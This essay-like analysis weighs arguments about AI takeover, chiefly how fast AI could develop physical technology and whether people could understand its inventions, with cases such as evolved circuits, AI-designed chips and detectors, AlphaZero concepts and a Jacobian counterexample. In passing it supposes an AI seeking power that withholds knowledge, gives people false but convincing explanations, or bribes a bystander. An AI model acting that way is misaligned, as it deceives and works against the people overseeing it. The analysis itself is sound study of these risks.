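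Laboratory work already seems to be part of why AI has advanced some fields faster than others. AI had brought major gains to biology more slowly than to mathematics or physics, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), because progress in biology depends on real-world experiments. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the risk of harm. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how to make trials faster, for example by doing some of the testing on computers. An AI that ignored the regulations could save some of this time, but it would still have to wait to learn about a side effect that took five years to appear, unless it found an early sign of it.

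### From one device to many

A single working device brings little power, and making more can be the hardest part. Works in Progress quotes an estimate that the most advanced transistors cost ten billion dollars per kilogram, although the silicon in them costs less than two dollars. Almost all the price comes from the difficulty of making them. An AI that designed a better processor would still need a chip factory, and it would need a new one if the design didn't suit any existing factory.

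Proteins are much easier to make, because cells already do it. A designer can encode the amino acid sequence in genetic material and let living ribosomes assemble the protein. A human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, while a laboratory machine takes two and a half minutes to add one, about 300 times as long.

Quantity would hardly be a problem with self-copying machines. Suppose the first one weighed a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and the number of machines doubled every hour, as in Drexler's calculation. There would be a gram of them after 40 hours and a tonne after 60. They would keep multiplying until they ran short of energy or raw materials. But engineers would have to make the first machine with ordinary tools, and the Nottingham experiments suggest how difficult that could be.

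Larger machines would take longer to copy. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers, and found that such an economy could double its stock of these systems in weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, a thousandfold increase would take about 40 weeks. That would be very fast for heavy industry, but the estimate assumes that the robots already exist.

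### Estimating the physical steps

Binder's study is the only public one Epoch AI could think of on how long a specific technology would take to develop under explicit assumptions about AI. Meanwhile, people make confident predictions about what AI would develop. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for instance, expects that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably need no more than a year or two to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Others expect *Dyson spheres*, vast arrays of solar collectors around a star.

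Epoch AI separates two claims behind such predictions. The first, which it considers quite plausible, is that AI systems would soon far surpass human experts once they had automated AI research. The second is that enough of these systems could build almost anything within a couple of years. The second claim assumes that technological progress is limited mainly by a shortage of very good workers, and few people have checked whether that is true.

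Epoch AI proposes to estimate separately for each technology how quickly AI could develop it. Researchers would first define the technology precisely, then state their assumptions about the AI, such as the number of systems, their speed and the equipment they control. They would then estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would need. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did something similar, without the assumptions about AI, for the kind of self-copying space probe that Bostrom describes. They started from a 1980s probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle every galaxy within reach.

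Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do by starting with systems that are easier to imagine. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If the billion systems could not, a smarter one still might, but the negative result would show which step it had to find a way around.

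Another objection is that such studies have a poor record. Epoch AI points to successes like Tsiolkovsky's rocket and Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, which preceded the actual satellites by about 19 years, though it admits that it picked these examples to make its point. Both men were right about what was possible, but neither calculation could have shown how long the engineering would take, and premise 4 often depends on that timing.

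### Delays and dead ends

Only a few of these limits would stop an invention altogether. No design can get around the speed of light or the laws of thermodynamics. A device could also be stable once it exists but have no workable method of construction, because its parts would stick together or react with one another during assembly. Diamond nanofactories might have this problem, though nobody has shown that they do. Even if they do, that wouldn't rule out molecular machines in general, because there are many other materials to try.

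The need for experiments, equipment, factories and trials is different, because enough time and resources can meet it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that an early superintelligence might not be able to build technology close to the physical limits. Their best guess is that it could, because they think the task is mostly reasoning and don't expect the testing to take very long. The evidence so far supports their claim about reasoning better than their claim about testing. AI has made it much easier to design proteins, but laboratories still have to find out which designs work, and the later stages of Drexler's route are largely untested.

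How long an AI takes to develop a technology could matter almost as much as whether it succeeds. A project that took ten years and several large laboratories would give people time to notice it and rivals time to catch up, but one that took six months might not.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and the takeover story in their book doesn't involve it. A less ambitious invention, such as a new drug or a better algorithm, could also bring an AI money and influence, and today's systems already help invent such things. But to become independent of people, an AI would need machines that could mine, build and repair without human help. Until it had them, it would depend on the people it was trying to overpower for physical work such as preparing samples and repairing microscopes.

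## What it means for a technology to be beyond human understanding

Premise 5 is that people will be unable to understand some of the technology that AI agents invent. Suppose an AI system designs a new processor. Engineers might see why it is fast as soon as they study it, even if they would never have thought of the design themselves. They might expect it to fail, because it relies on an effect they have never heard of. They might build it, measure its speed and still be unable to say why it is so fast. Or perhaps no human could ever follow the true explanation.

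Someone might describe any of these processors as beyond human understanding, but the obstacle is different each time:

| Kind of technology | What people cannot do | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | Think of the design before they see it | Seeing the design |
| Unrecognised | Tell from the design that it will work | Learning some missing facts |
| Unexplained | Say why it works, although they can see that it does | Finding an explanation, perhaps after long research |
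| Closed to humans | Grasp any correct explanation of it | Nothing, unless human minds change |

A technology can move from one row to another. For example, engineers might expect the processor to fail, build it anyway, find that it works, and take ten years to discover why.

### Designs nobody would have thought of

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than any human's. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, quotes this anecdote and calls the general problem of predicting what a smarter agent will do *Vingean unpredictability*. If people could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, they could play as well as Deep Blue by making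 those moves.

This kind of unpredictability differs from randomness. Suppose someone playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its possible next moves, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the forecast of the game's result is very different. A move that seemed unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the player has probably missed something.

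*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the point about Deep Blue into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

The proof applies only to people working without help, since anyone with a copy of the program could run it to see what it would do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes an explicit exception for "machine aid". The proof also covers only the prediction of exact actions, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict the outcome. He quotes two writers who think a good deal more is predictable. Bostrom expects to foresee some of what a superintelligence would do from its creators' values, and the physicist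 Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

In a second paper, Yampolskiy describes an unpredictable decision that people could understand afterwards. A chess program sacrifices its queen, then explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A human player might never have found the sacrifice but could check the explanation. AI systems will almost certainly produce unforeseen technology, as human inventors always have, but this alone does not support premise 5.

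### Designs that rely on unknown facts

Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of bringing in cold water from a river. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example of showing this person a sketch of an air conditioner, without running the machine or explaining it. An air conditioner compresses a fluid, which heats it. It then releases the heat outdoors and lets the fluid expand, which cools it. Someone who didn't know how pressure affects temperature would have no reason to think the machine in the sketch would cool anything.

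Arbital calls an agent *strongly cognitively uncontainable* if it can use facts people don't know to make plans they couldn't recognise in advance as likely to succeed. An 11th-century reader who couldn't recognise that an air conditioner would work isn't necessarily less intelligent than a modern engineer. A good teacher could supply the missing facts in a course of lessons, but without a teacher people took about 900 years to get from cooling a house with river water to air conditioning. An AI seeking power at people's expense would have a reason not to teach them, so the time they would need to discover the facts themselves might matter more than how hard the facts were to learn.

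Unrecognised plans are most likely in a *rich domain*. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if it has too many possibilities for people to find all the best strategies by searching and its known rules don't make it easy to prove that a given result is impossible. Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a person who knows the basic strategies can always get at least a draw, even against a superintelligence.

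This is true only if the program can do nothing but make moves on the board. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that uses its computer's transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Its options would then include anything it could do in the physical world, which is a very rich domain.

Engineering is rich too, but parts of it have firm limits. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that we understand chemistry well enough to know that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. Another argument, against faster-than-light travel, is that it would make it harder to explain why nobody from another star has reached us. Such arguments can rule out certain inventions, but they can't show that people would recognise every invention that remains possible.

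The main argument on the other side is that people in the 10th century couldn't have anticipated what people in the 20th could do, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the relevant laws of nature. The comparison probably exaggerates how much is unknown today, since people then had no thermometers, let alone a theory of heat, while engineers now have well-tested theories of ordinary matter. But much remains unknown about details such as how a protein behaves inside a cell or what persuades people, and a technology could depend on those rather than on new laws of physics.

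People might also recognise only part of an unfamiliar machine. Arbital's example is a giant alien device with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carried electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Engineers could use the parts they recognised to decide where to start testing.

### Machines that work for reasons nobody can find

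People used technology they couldn't explain long before AI. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show how it reduces inflammation until 1971. Until then, doctors could learn from experience that it worked, what dose to give, and some of its dangers.

The philosophical literature on this problem begins largely with computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if that person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes knowing all of these elements impossible.

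Most simulations involve so many fast and complicated calculations that no person or group could reproduce them in practice. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. People would still have to find properties such as temperature and turbulence in the huge amount of data it produced. Humphreys thinks practical limits matter to philosophy because they affect what science can do. A weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting, even if its answer is correct.

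Neural networks can be opaque for similar reasons. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz's view that people can't follow a network's calculations within a reasonable time. Company secrecy is only part of the problem. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how a network learns. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that some systems can rewrite their own programs while they run, so nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running.

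But people can understand a process fairly well even when it is opaque in Humphreys's sense. Nobody follows every calculation in a weather simulation, yet a meteorologist can often explain why the simulated storm formed. As *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues, a single system can have several legitimate explanations that deal with different elements of it. For premise 5, the important case is a technology with no available explanation, at any level of detail, that would let people predict what it will do in new conditions and change it. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits these cases better than a strict division into opaque and transparent.

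Evidence that people can't follow a neural network's calculations is only indirect evidence about whether they could understand its inventions, because a device can be much simpler than the thinking that produced it. The evidence is more direct when the invention is a neural network or contains one.

Some opacity may have a more fundamental cause than the number of calculations. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses Humphreys's later idea of *representational opacity*, which concerns how a network represents the world. When scientists choose the features a program will use, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, they know what each one means. A network that constructs its own features may pick out aspects of reality that people are "perhaps not even able to interpret".

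### Things no human could grasp

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known definition of what it means for something to be beyond a mind's understanding in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and a human may be able to grasp things that a monkey can't. McGinn sees no reason why humans shouldn't have similar limits.

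McGinn is interested in whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People can examine their experiences by introspection, but this doesn't reveal how those experiences depend on the brain. McGinn concludes that humans cannot understand the property that produces consciousness, although it is natural and the right kind of mind could understand it. McGinn also notes that people can recognise a problem without being able to formulate its solution.

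McGinn's definition could apply to technology, but the argument about introspection doesn't carry over. Engineers would study a strange processor from the outside and could take it apart. To show that it was closed to humans, someone would need a separate reason to think that people couldn't form any concepts that would explain how it worked.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, say that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory of something with having one but being unable to grasp it intuitively. In their view, McGinn's evidence of bewilderment supports at most the second, and people might still be able to find the true theory and write it down.

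Quantum mechanics may be an example of such a theory. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* says that even most physicists can't make sense of it, and that they accept it because it predicts experiments extremely accurately. Yet it has led to lasers and semiconductors. Engineers can predict how a laser will behave and can change its design, so in practical terms they understand lasers quite well, even if they find the underlying theory strange. They could understand an AI's invention in the same way, even if the theory behind it were just as strange.

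Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, considers the more radical possibility that understanding physical reality requires an idea humans can never have. This idea would be as basic as that of a question, which a paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of.

Wolpert distinguishes what is beyond human understanding from what is merely unknown. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand what the number would mean. He also excludes Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that certain formal systems can't prove every true statement they can express. People can describe and even prove this limitation, so it isn't beyond their imagination.

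One of Wolpert's reasons for pessimism is evolutionary. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour minds with little more ability than survival requires. We would be lucky if those abilities were also enough to understand everything. This is a good reason to doubt that humans can understand the whole of reality, but it doesn't show that any particular machine is beyond human understanding.

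A second reason is statistical. As far as anyone knows, none of the billions of other species that have lived on Earth could fully understand physical reality. Wolpert infers that humans probably can't either, using a rule from probability theory that puts the chance of success after n straight failures at 1/(n + 2), or about one in a billion for a billion species. He admits that this argument is crude. The same calculation would wrongly imply that humans almost certainly can't do calculus, because no other species can.

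Wolpert also points out that all human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. This may be the form reality takes, or only the form people can think in. Technology gives people a little more to work with than reality in general, because an AI that orders a device from a factory has to supply finite instructions. People could at least read those instructions and test the device, but the reason it works might still not fit into a finite explanation.

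Wolpert doesn't think anyone can settle the matter with present abilities. People can't rule out that something inconceivable affects what they observe, but they can't identify an example either. Engineers with a device they couldn't explain would be in the same position, because nothing they observed would show whether the device was beyond human understanding or they just hadn't found the explanation yet.

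### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove two impossibility results beyond unpredictability. The paper defines *unexplainability* as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. It defines *incomprehensibility* as the impossibility of any human completely understanding any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

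Both definitions set a very high standard. A completely accurate account of a car engine would include the motion of every molecule of fuel, and no mechanic could understand it. Mechanics can still predict what the engine will do and repair it using a much simpler account.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. Listing every fact and every weight in the network would explain very little. Naming the two most important facts would be clearer but would leave out 98 others that also affected the decision. How much this omission matters depends on how well the short explanation predicts the network's decisions. A bank would understand a good deal about the network if the explanation correctly predicted 95 of the next 100 decisions, but much less if it predicted only 60.

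Another argument compares explanation to compressing a computer file. There are 2ᴺ different strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Yampolskiy infers that no method can turn every decision into a shorter explanation that keeps all the relevant information. But useful machines often have repeated patterns that can be described briefly. A memory chip repeats the same small circuit billions of times, so a short description covers most of it. An explanation can also leave out details that are irrelevant to what people want to know.

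Yampolskiy also appeals to the limits of the human mind. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. Yampolskiy predicts a barrier to understanding any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. The memory argument is stronger than the IQ argument, because IQ scores compare people with one another and don't measure how much thinking a concept requires. But people use paper, diagrams and computers to work with far more than seven items.

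The final argument treats an AI's decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as proofs. Since Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. The paper acknowledges that translating decisions into mathematics may not preserve their meaning. And if a statement has no proof in a given system, an AI that used only that system couldn't prove it either, so the argument doesn't show that an AI could understand something humans couldn't.

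The arguments about length and memory make it plausible that people will be unable to explain some technology in practice, but they don't show that any technology is impossible in principle for humans to understand. Yampolskiy concedes that, given infinite time, people would in theory belong to the same class of computing machine as a superintelligence.

### Deutsch and the reach of explanation

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that humans can understand anything that anyone can explain. Deutsch expects an explanation to do more than predict successfully. Barnum (2012), reviewing the book, summarizes Deutsch's idea of a good explanation as a conjecture about the world that accounts for what people observe, survives attempts to refute it and is hard to alter without spoiling it.

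The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality might be as far beyond humans as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a reply quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch argues that if humans lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper already do. If humans lack something that no amount of computing could supply, he argues, then the world isn't explicable, and believing that is like believing in the supernatural.

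The first part of the reply is strong in principle but weaker in practice. If an explanation had ten billion steps, a person checking one step a second for eight hours a day would need about 950 years to check them all. A computer could check them in seconds, but the person would then know only that the steps were correct.

Participants in the discussion distinguish following a procedure from understanding it. One says a kindergarten pupil could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing what they were for. The same participant argues that when a person uses a pencil, the understanding may belong to the person and pencil together. A pencil helps someone understand when the important results end up in that person's head, where they can reason further with them. Whether a person could understand an AI's invention in this way depends on whether its ten billion steps had a useful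 summary.

The second part of Deutsch's reply is weaker. A theory that humans couldn't understand needn't be supernatural, just as quantum theory isn't supernatural even though chimpanzees can't understand it. McGinn makes the same point about closed theories. Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have become *universal explainers*, able to create any explanation there is. But this seems hard to check, since people can't list the explanations they are unable to think of.

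Deutsch's optimism has some historical support. The philosopher John Locke thought that the true science of matter would always be beyond human reach, and even McGinn says that Locke now seems to have been wrong. Failing to explain something for a long time is therefore poor evidence that nobody ever will. But Locke wrote in the 17th century, and this progress took hundreds of years. Even if Deutsch is right about what humans can eventually understand, they might be unable to understand a new machine when they need to.

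### One person, many experts or people with AI

Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time, so whether a technology is beyond human understanding depends partly on who has to understand it. If everyone had to, most existing technology would already qualify. Requiring a single expert to understand all of it would still be too strict, because the knowledge needed to design and build an airliner is spread across many specialists.

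A community of experts is a more sensible standard. A thousand people could check the explanation with ten billion steps in about a year. But if each of them understood only their own ten million steps, and nobody knew how the parts affected one another, the group couldn't predict what the machine would do in new conditions. Dividing the work therefore helps most when a machine has fairly separate parts.

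AI could also help people understand a technology. *Solving the Black Box Problem* argues that better techniques for explaining opaque systems can make previously unknowable things knowable. An AI might find the useful summary of the ten billion steps, or teach people the facts they lack. If the AI is willing to help and good at teaching, a technology is less likely to stay unrecognised or unexplained for long.

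Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could give people false explanations designed to convince them. One precaution would be to use an explanation to make predictions the AI hadn't supplied, and then test them. For example, if engineers could use an AI's explanation of a processor to predict how the processor would behave at a new temperature and to change its design successfully, they would have good evidence that they understood it. Engineers who could only repeat the explanation might not understand the processor at all.

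### How long the ignorance has to last

The argument about power-seeking requires only that people don't recognise a technology, or can't explain it, for as long as an AI needs to gain power with it. Premise 5 would be hard to defend if it required a technology that humans could never understand, because nobody has an example of one or knows how to recognise one.

Suppose an AI could build and use a new machine in six months, and human experts would need two years to learn why it worked. They would understand it eventually, but for 18 months the AI would have a technology they could at best observe. If the AI needed ten years to build the machine and people could study it throughout, they would probably understand it before it was finished. Premise 5 therefore depends on how fast an AI can turn its ideas into working technology, as well as on how difficult those ideas are.

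AI systems could also invent technologies faster than people can explain them. If they produced 12 unexplained technologies a year and experts explained four, 40 would remain unexplained after five years. This would be true even if Deutsch were right and people could eventually understand every one of them. The backlog would be smaller if AI helped explain the technologies, or if people refused to use a technology until they understood it.

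## How well people have understood designs and proofs made by machines

Premise 5 depends partly on how long people take to explain what machines invent. Since the 1990s, computers have produced designs that puzzled engineers, and in 2026 they began to settle famous mathematical problems, so there are some real cases to examine.

### An evolved circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a program that imitates natural selection to produce an electronic circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit ran on a chip made of logic cells that a user can rewire by loading a new configuration. The program began with random configurations for a block of 100 cells, tested each one on the real chip, and made new configurations by combining the best and changing them slightly at random. After a few thousand generations, the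 circuit could distinguish the tones reliably.

Anyone could check that the circuit worked by playing the two tones and watching the output, but explaining how it worked was much harder. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the signal, but this circuit had no clock. Some of its cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well if Thompson held those cells in a fixed state. It also became less reliable on a different part of the chip or at an unusual temperature. Evolution had apparently used physical properties of that particular piece of silicon that engineers ignore when they treat a chip as purely digital.

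Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later explained much of the circuit's behaviour, though not every detail of how it timed the tones. Until then, the circuit was a clear example of an unexplained technology, and nobody could safely predict how it would behave on another chip.

### Radio chips with random-looking shapes

In chips that handle very high-frequency radio signals, the shapes of the metal parts strongly affect how the signals behave. Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras write in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (December 2024) that designing these chips can require years of expertise, and that engineers usually start from a few standard templates. In their method, an engineer specifies the electromagnetic behaviour, and a program searches for a shape that produces it. A neural network speeds up the search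 by replacing the slow electromagnetic simulations.

*Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, published by Electronics Online, reports that an AI method for designing wireless chips produces complex structures in minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks. A related conference paper, *IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024), reports an amplifier that covers 23.6 to 37.3 gigahertz. Kaushik Sengupta, who runs the Princeton laboratory, said of the random-looking shapes, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

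This remark supports a weaker claim than the one people often cite it to prove, that AI already builds things beyond human understanding. The shapes obey equations that physicists have known since the 19th century, and an engineer can simulate any of the shapes to find out how it will behave. But engineers lack a short explanation of why one shape works better than another, which would let them improve the designs by hand. Sengupta was also describing new designs, so the remark is poor evidence about what engineers might learn from studying them for several years.

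A short explanation of why a machine's design works might be hard to find. A grid of 17 by 17 squares, each either metal or empty, has about 10⁸⁷ possible layouts, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A search can find a good layout without using any general rule that a person could learn from it.

Machines can also produce such designs without neural networks. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a researcher named Chenna who designs radio chips by guided random search, using no training data. The Princeton designs used one layer of metal, while Chenna's use several of the roughly two dozen that a modern chip can have. The extra layers make the chips smaller and better, but they also give anyone trying to explain the chips more parts to consider at once.

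### Detectors for gravitational waves

The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, by splitting a laser beam and sending the halves down two perpendicular 4-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts, and the difference shows up when the beams meet again. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for better detector layouts.

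Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million arrangements. To avoid testing them one by one, the researchers simulated a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. The program could make any component fully transparent, which in effect removed it, so a single grid could represent a huge number of layouts. A three-by-three grid had up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid had 463. The search ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

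For comparison, the researchers took Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors, and tuned its settings for each purpose. A design that beat the tuned Voyager therefore needed a better layout as well as better settings. The search found more than 50 such designs:

| Purpose | Frequencies (hertz) | Largest gain in sensitivity over the tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times |
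| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times |

A detector that is twice as sensitive can pick up signals from twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. The best design for detecting neutron star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could observe nearly 69 times as many.

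The program's designs came without explanations, so the researchers had to work out the reasons for them. They made each component either as transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if sensitivity hardly fell. They then replaced complicated parts with simpler ones that did the same job. Most of the designs they studied shared an unusual L-shaped layout. In the general-purpose detector, for example, two 36-watt lasers feed the arms from the side, instead of a single 152-watt laser feeding both through a beam splitter.

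The supernova detector includes two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each. The pressure of light moves them, and they behave like a spring that amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The researchers tested this explanation by giving the mirrors infinite mass in the simulation, so that light couldn't move them, and the amplification disappeared. Physicists already knew about such "optical springs" but had not used them in this way.

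Krenn and colleagues also understood the layout well enough to change it. Synchronizing two separate lasers may be too difficult with current technology, so they suggested splitting the beam of a single laser near the corner of the L.

The work also shows how a design can pass a test and still be bad. When the researchers measured sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program found detectors that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies. Later they found that their simplified designs had far too much noise from heat, which the search had largely ignored. They reduced it by raising the minimum length of the light paths from 10 centimetres to 5 metres. All these results come from simulations, and a working detector might reveal other problems.

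The researchers explained only three of the designs in detail. They gave up half the neutron-star design's sensitivity to make it simpler, so the detector they explained differs somewhat from the one the program found. They put all the designs in a public collection, hoping other physicists would find new ideas there.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in the program's neural network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

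The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with one it rejected, and looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ is the list for the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the list for the rejected one, so the concept is at least as strong throughout the chosen line. (If AlphaZero chose a line in order to avoid something, the inequality goes the other way.) Among the directions that met this condition, the method selected one with mostly zero entries, to keep the concept simple.

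Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know it, and discarded the 97.6% that failed this test. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 concepts would pass both tests.

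Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results don't identify the players:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
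| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are based on a small number of puzzles. The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 before the lessons and 24 of 52 afterwards, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The study is encouraging, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate how much the grandmasters learned.

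One concept involved making the opponent weaken their own position. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked the opponent into moving a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move exposed the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could gain an advantage by sacrificing its queen a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

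Another player failed to learn a concept about gaining space while behind in material. The player chose AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one. Several grandmasters also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else, perhaps because their older habits were stronger.

The later version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says that these concepts are difficult to name without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters learned them from examples, as chess students often do. They could then predict more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions, which is part of understanding, even if they couldn't state a rule.

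But the researchers chose concepts that a weaker program could learn. The study shows that grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's concepts that were new to them, but it doesn't show what share of all its concepts people could learn.

### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

A *polynomial map* turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible nearby, because different inputs close to that point have different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map must be reversible.

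On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's Claude Fable model. The announcement was casual enough to provide a headline for Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
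- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't show which of them was the input. Readers can check this by hand. For the second point, the last expression is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

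This settled the question but didn't explain where the formula came from. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), published the day after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the formula looked like "a massive miracle". About 1,300 terms had to vanish for the determinant to be constant, but each of the three polynomials had at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would have been very unlikely to find the formula.

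By then, mathematicians had found a geometric explanation, which Tao sets out in his post. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. If the product is (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), for instance, the linear factor could be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3, with the other two making up the quadratic. Three different inputs give the same output, so the multiplication isn't reversible. But it is reversible among inputs close to a given one. If the linear factor was t − 1 and both factors change very slightly, the linear factor's root will still be close to 1 and easy to tell from the other two.

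A linear polynomial has two coefficients and a quadratic has three, so a pair has five. Imposing two equations on these coefficients leaves three dimensions. For a suitable choice of equations, three freely chosen numbers describe the remaining pairs, and multiplying the two polynomials in each pair gives essentially Fable's formula. The three points in the counterexample correspond to the three ways of choosing the linear factor.

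After a day, Tao understood nearly all of the proof, but one step still puzzled him. A calculation shows that the remaining pairs correspond exactly to ordinary three-dimensional space, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this, and verification couldn't provide one.

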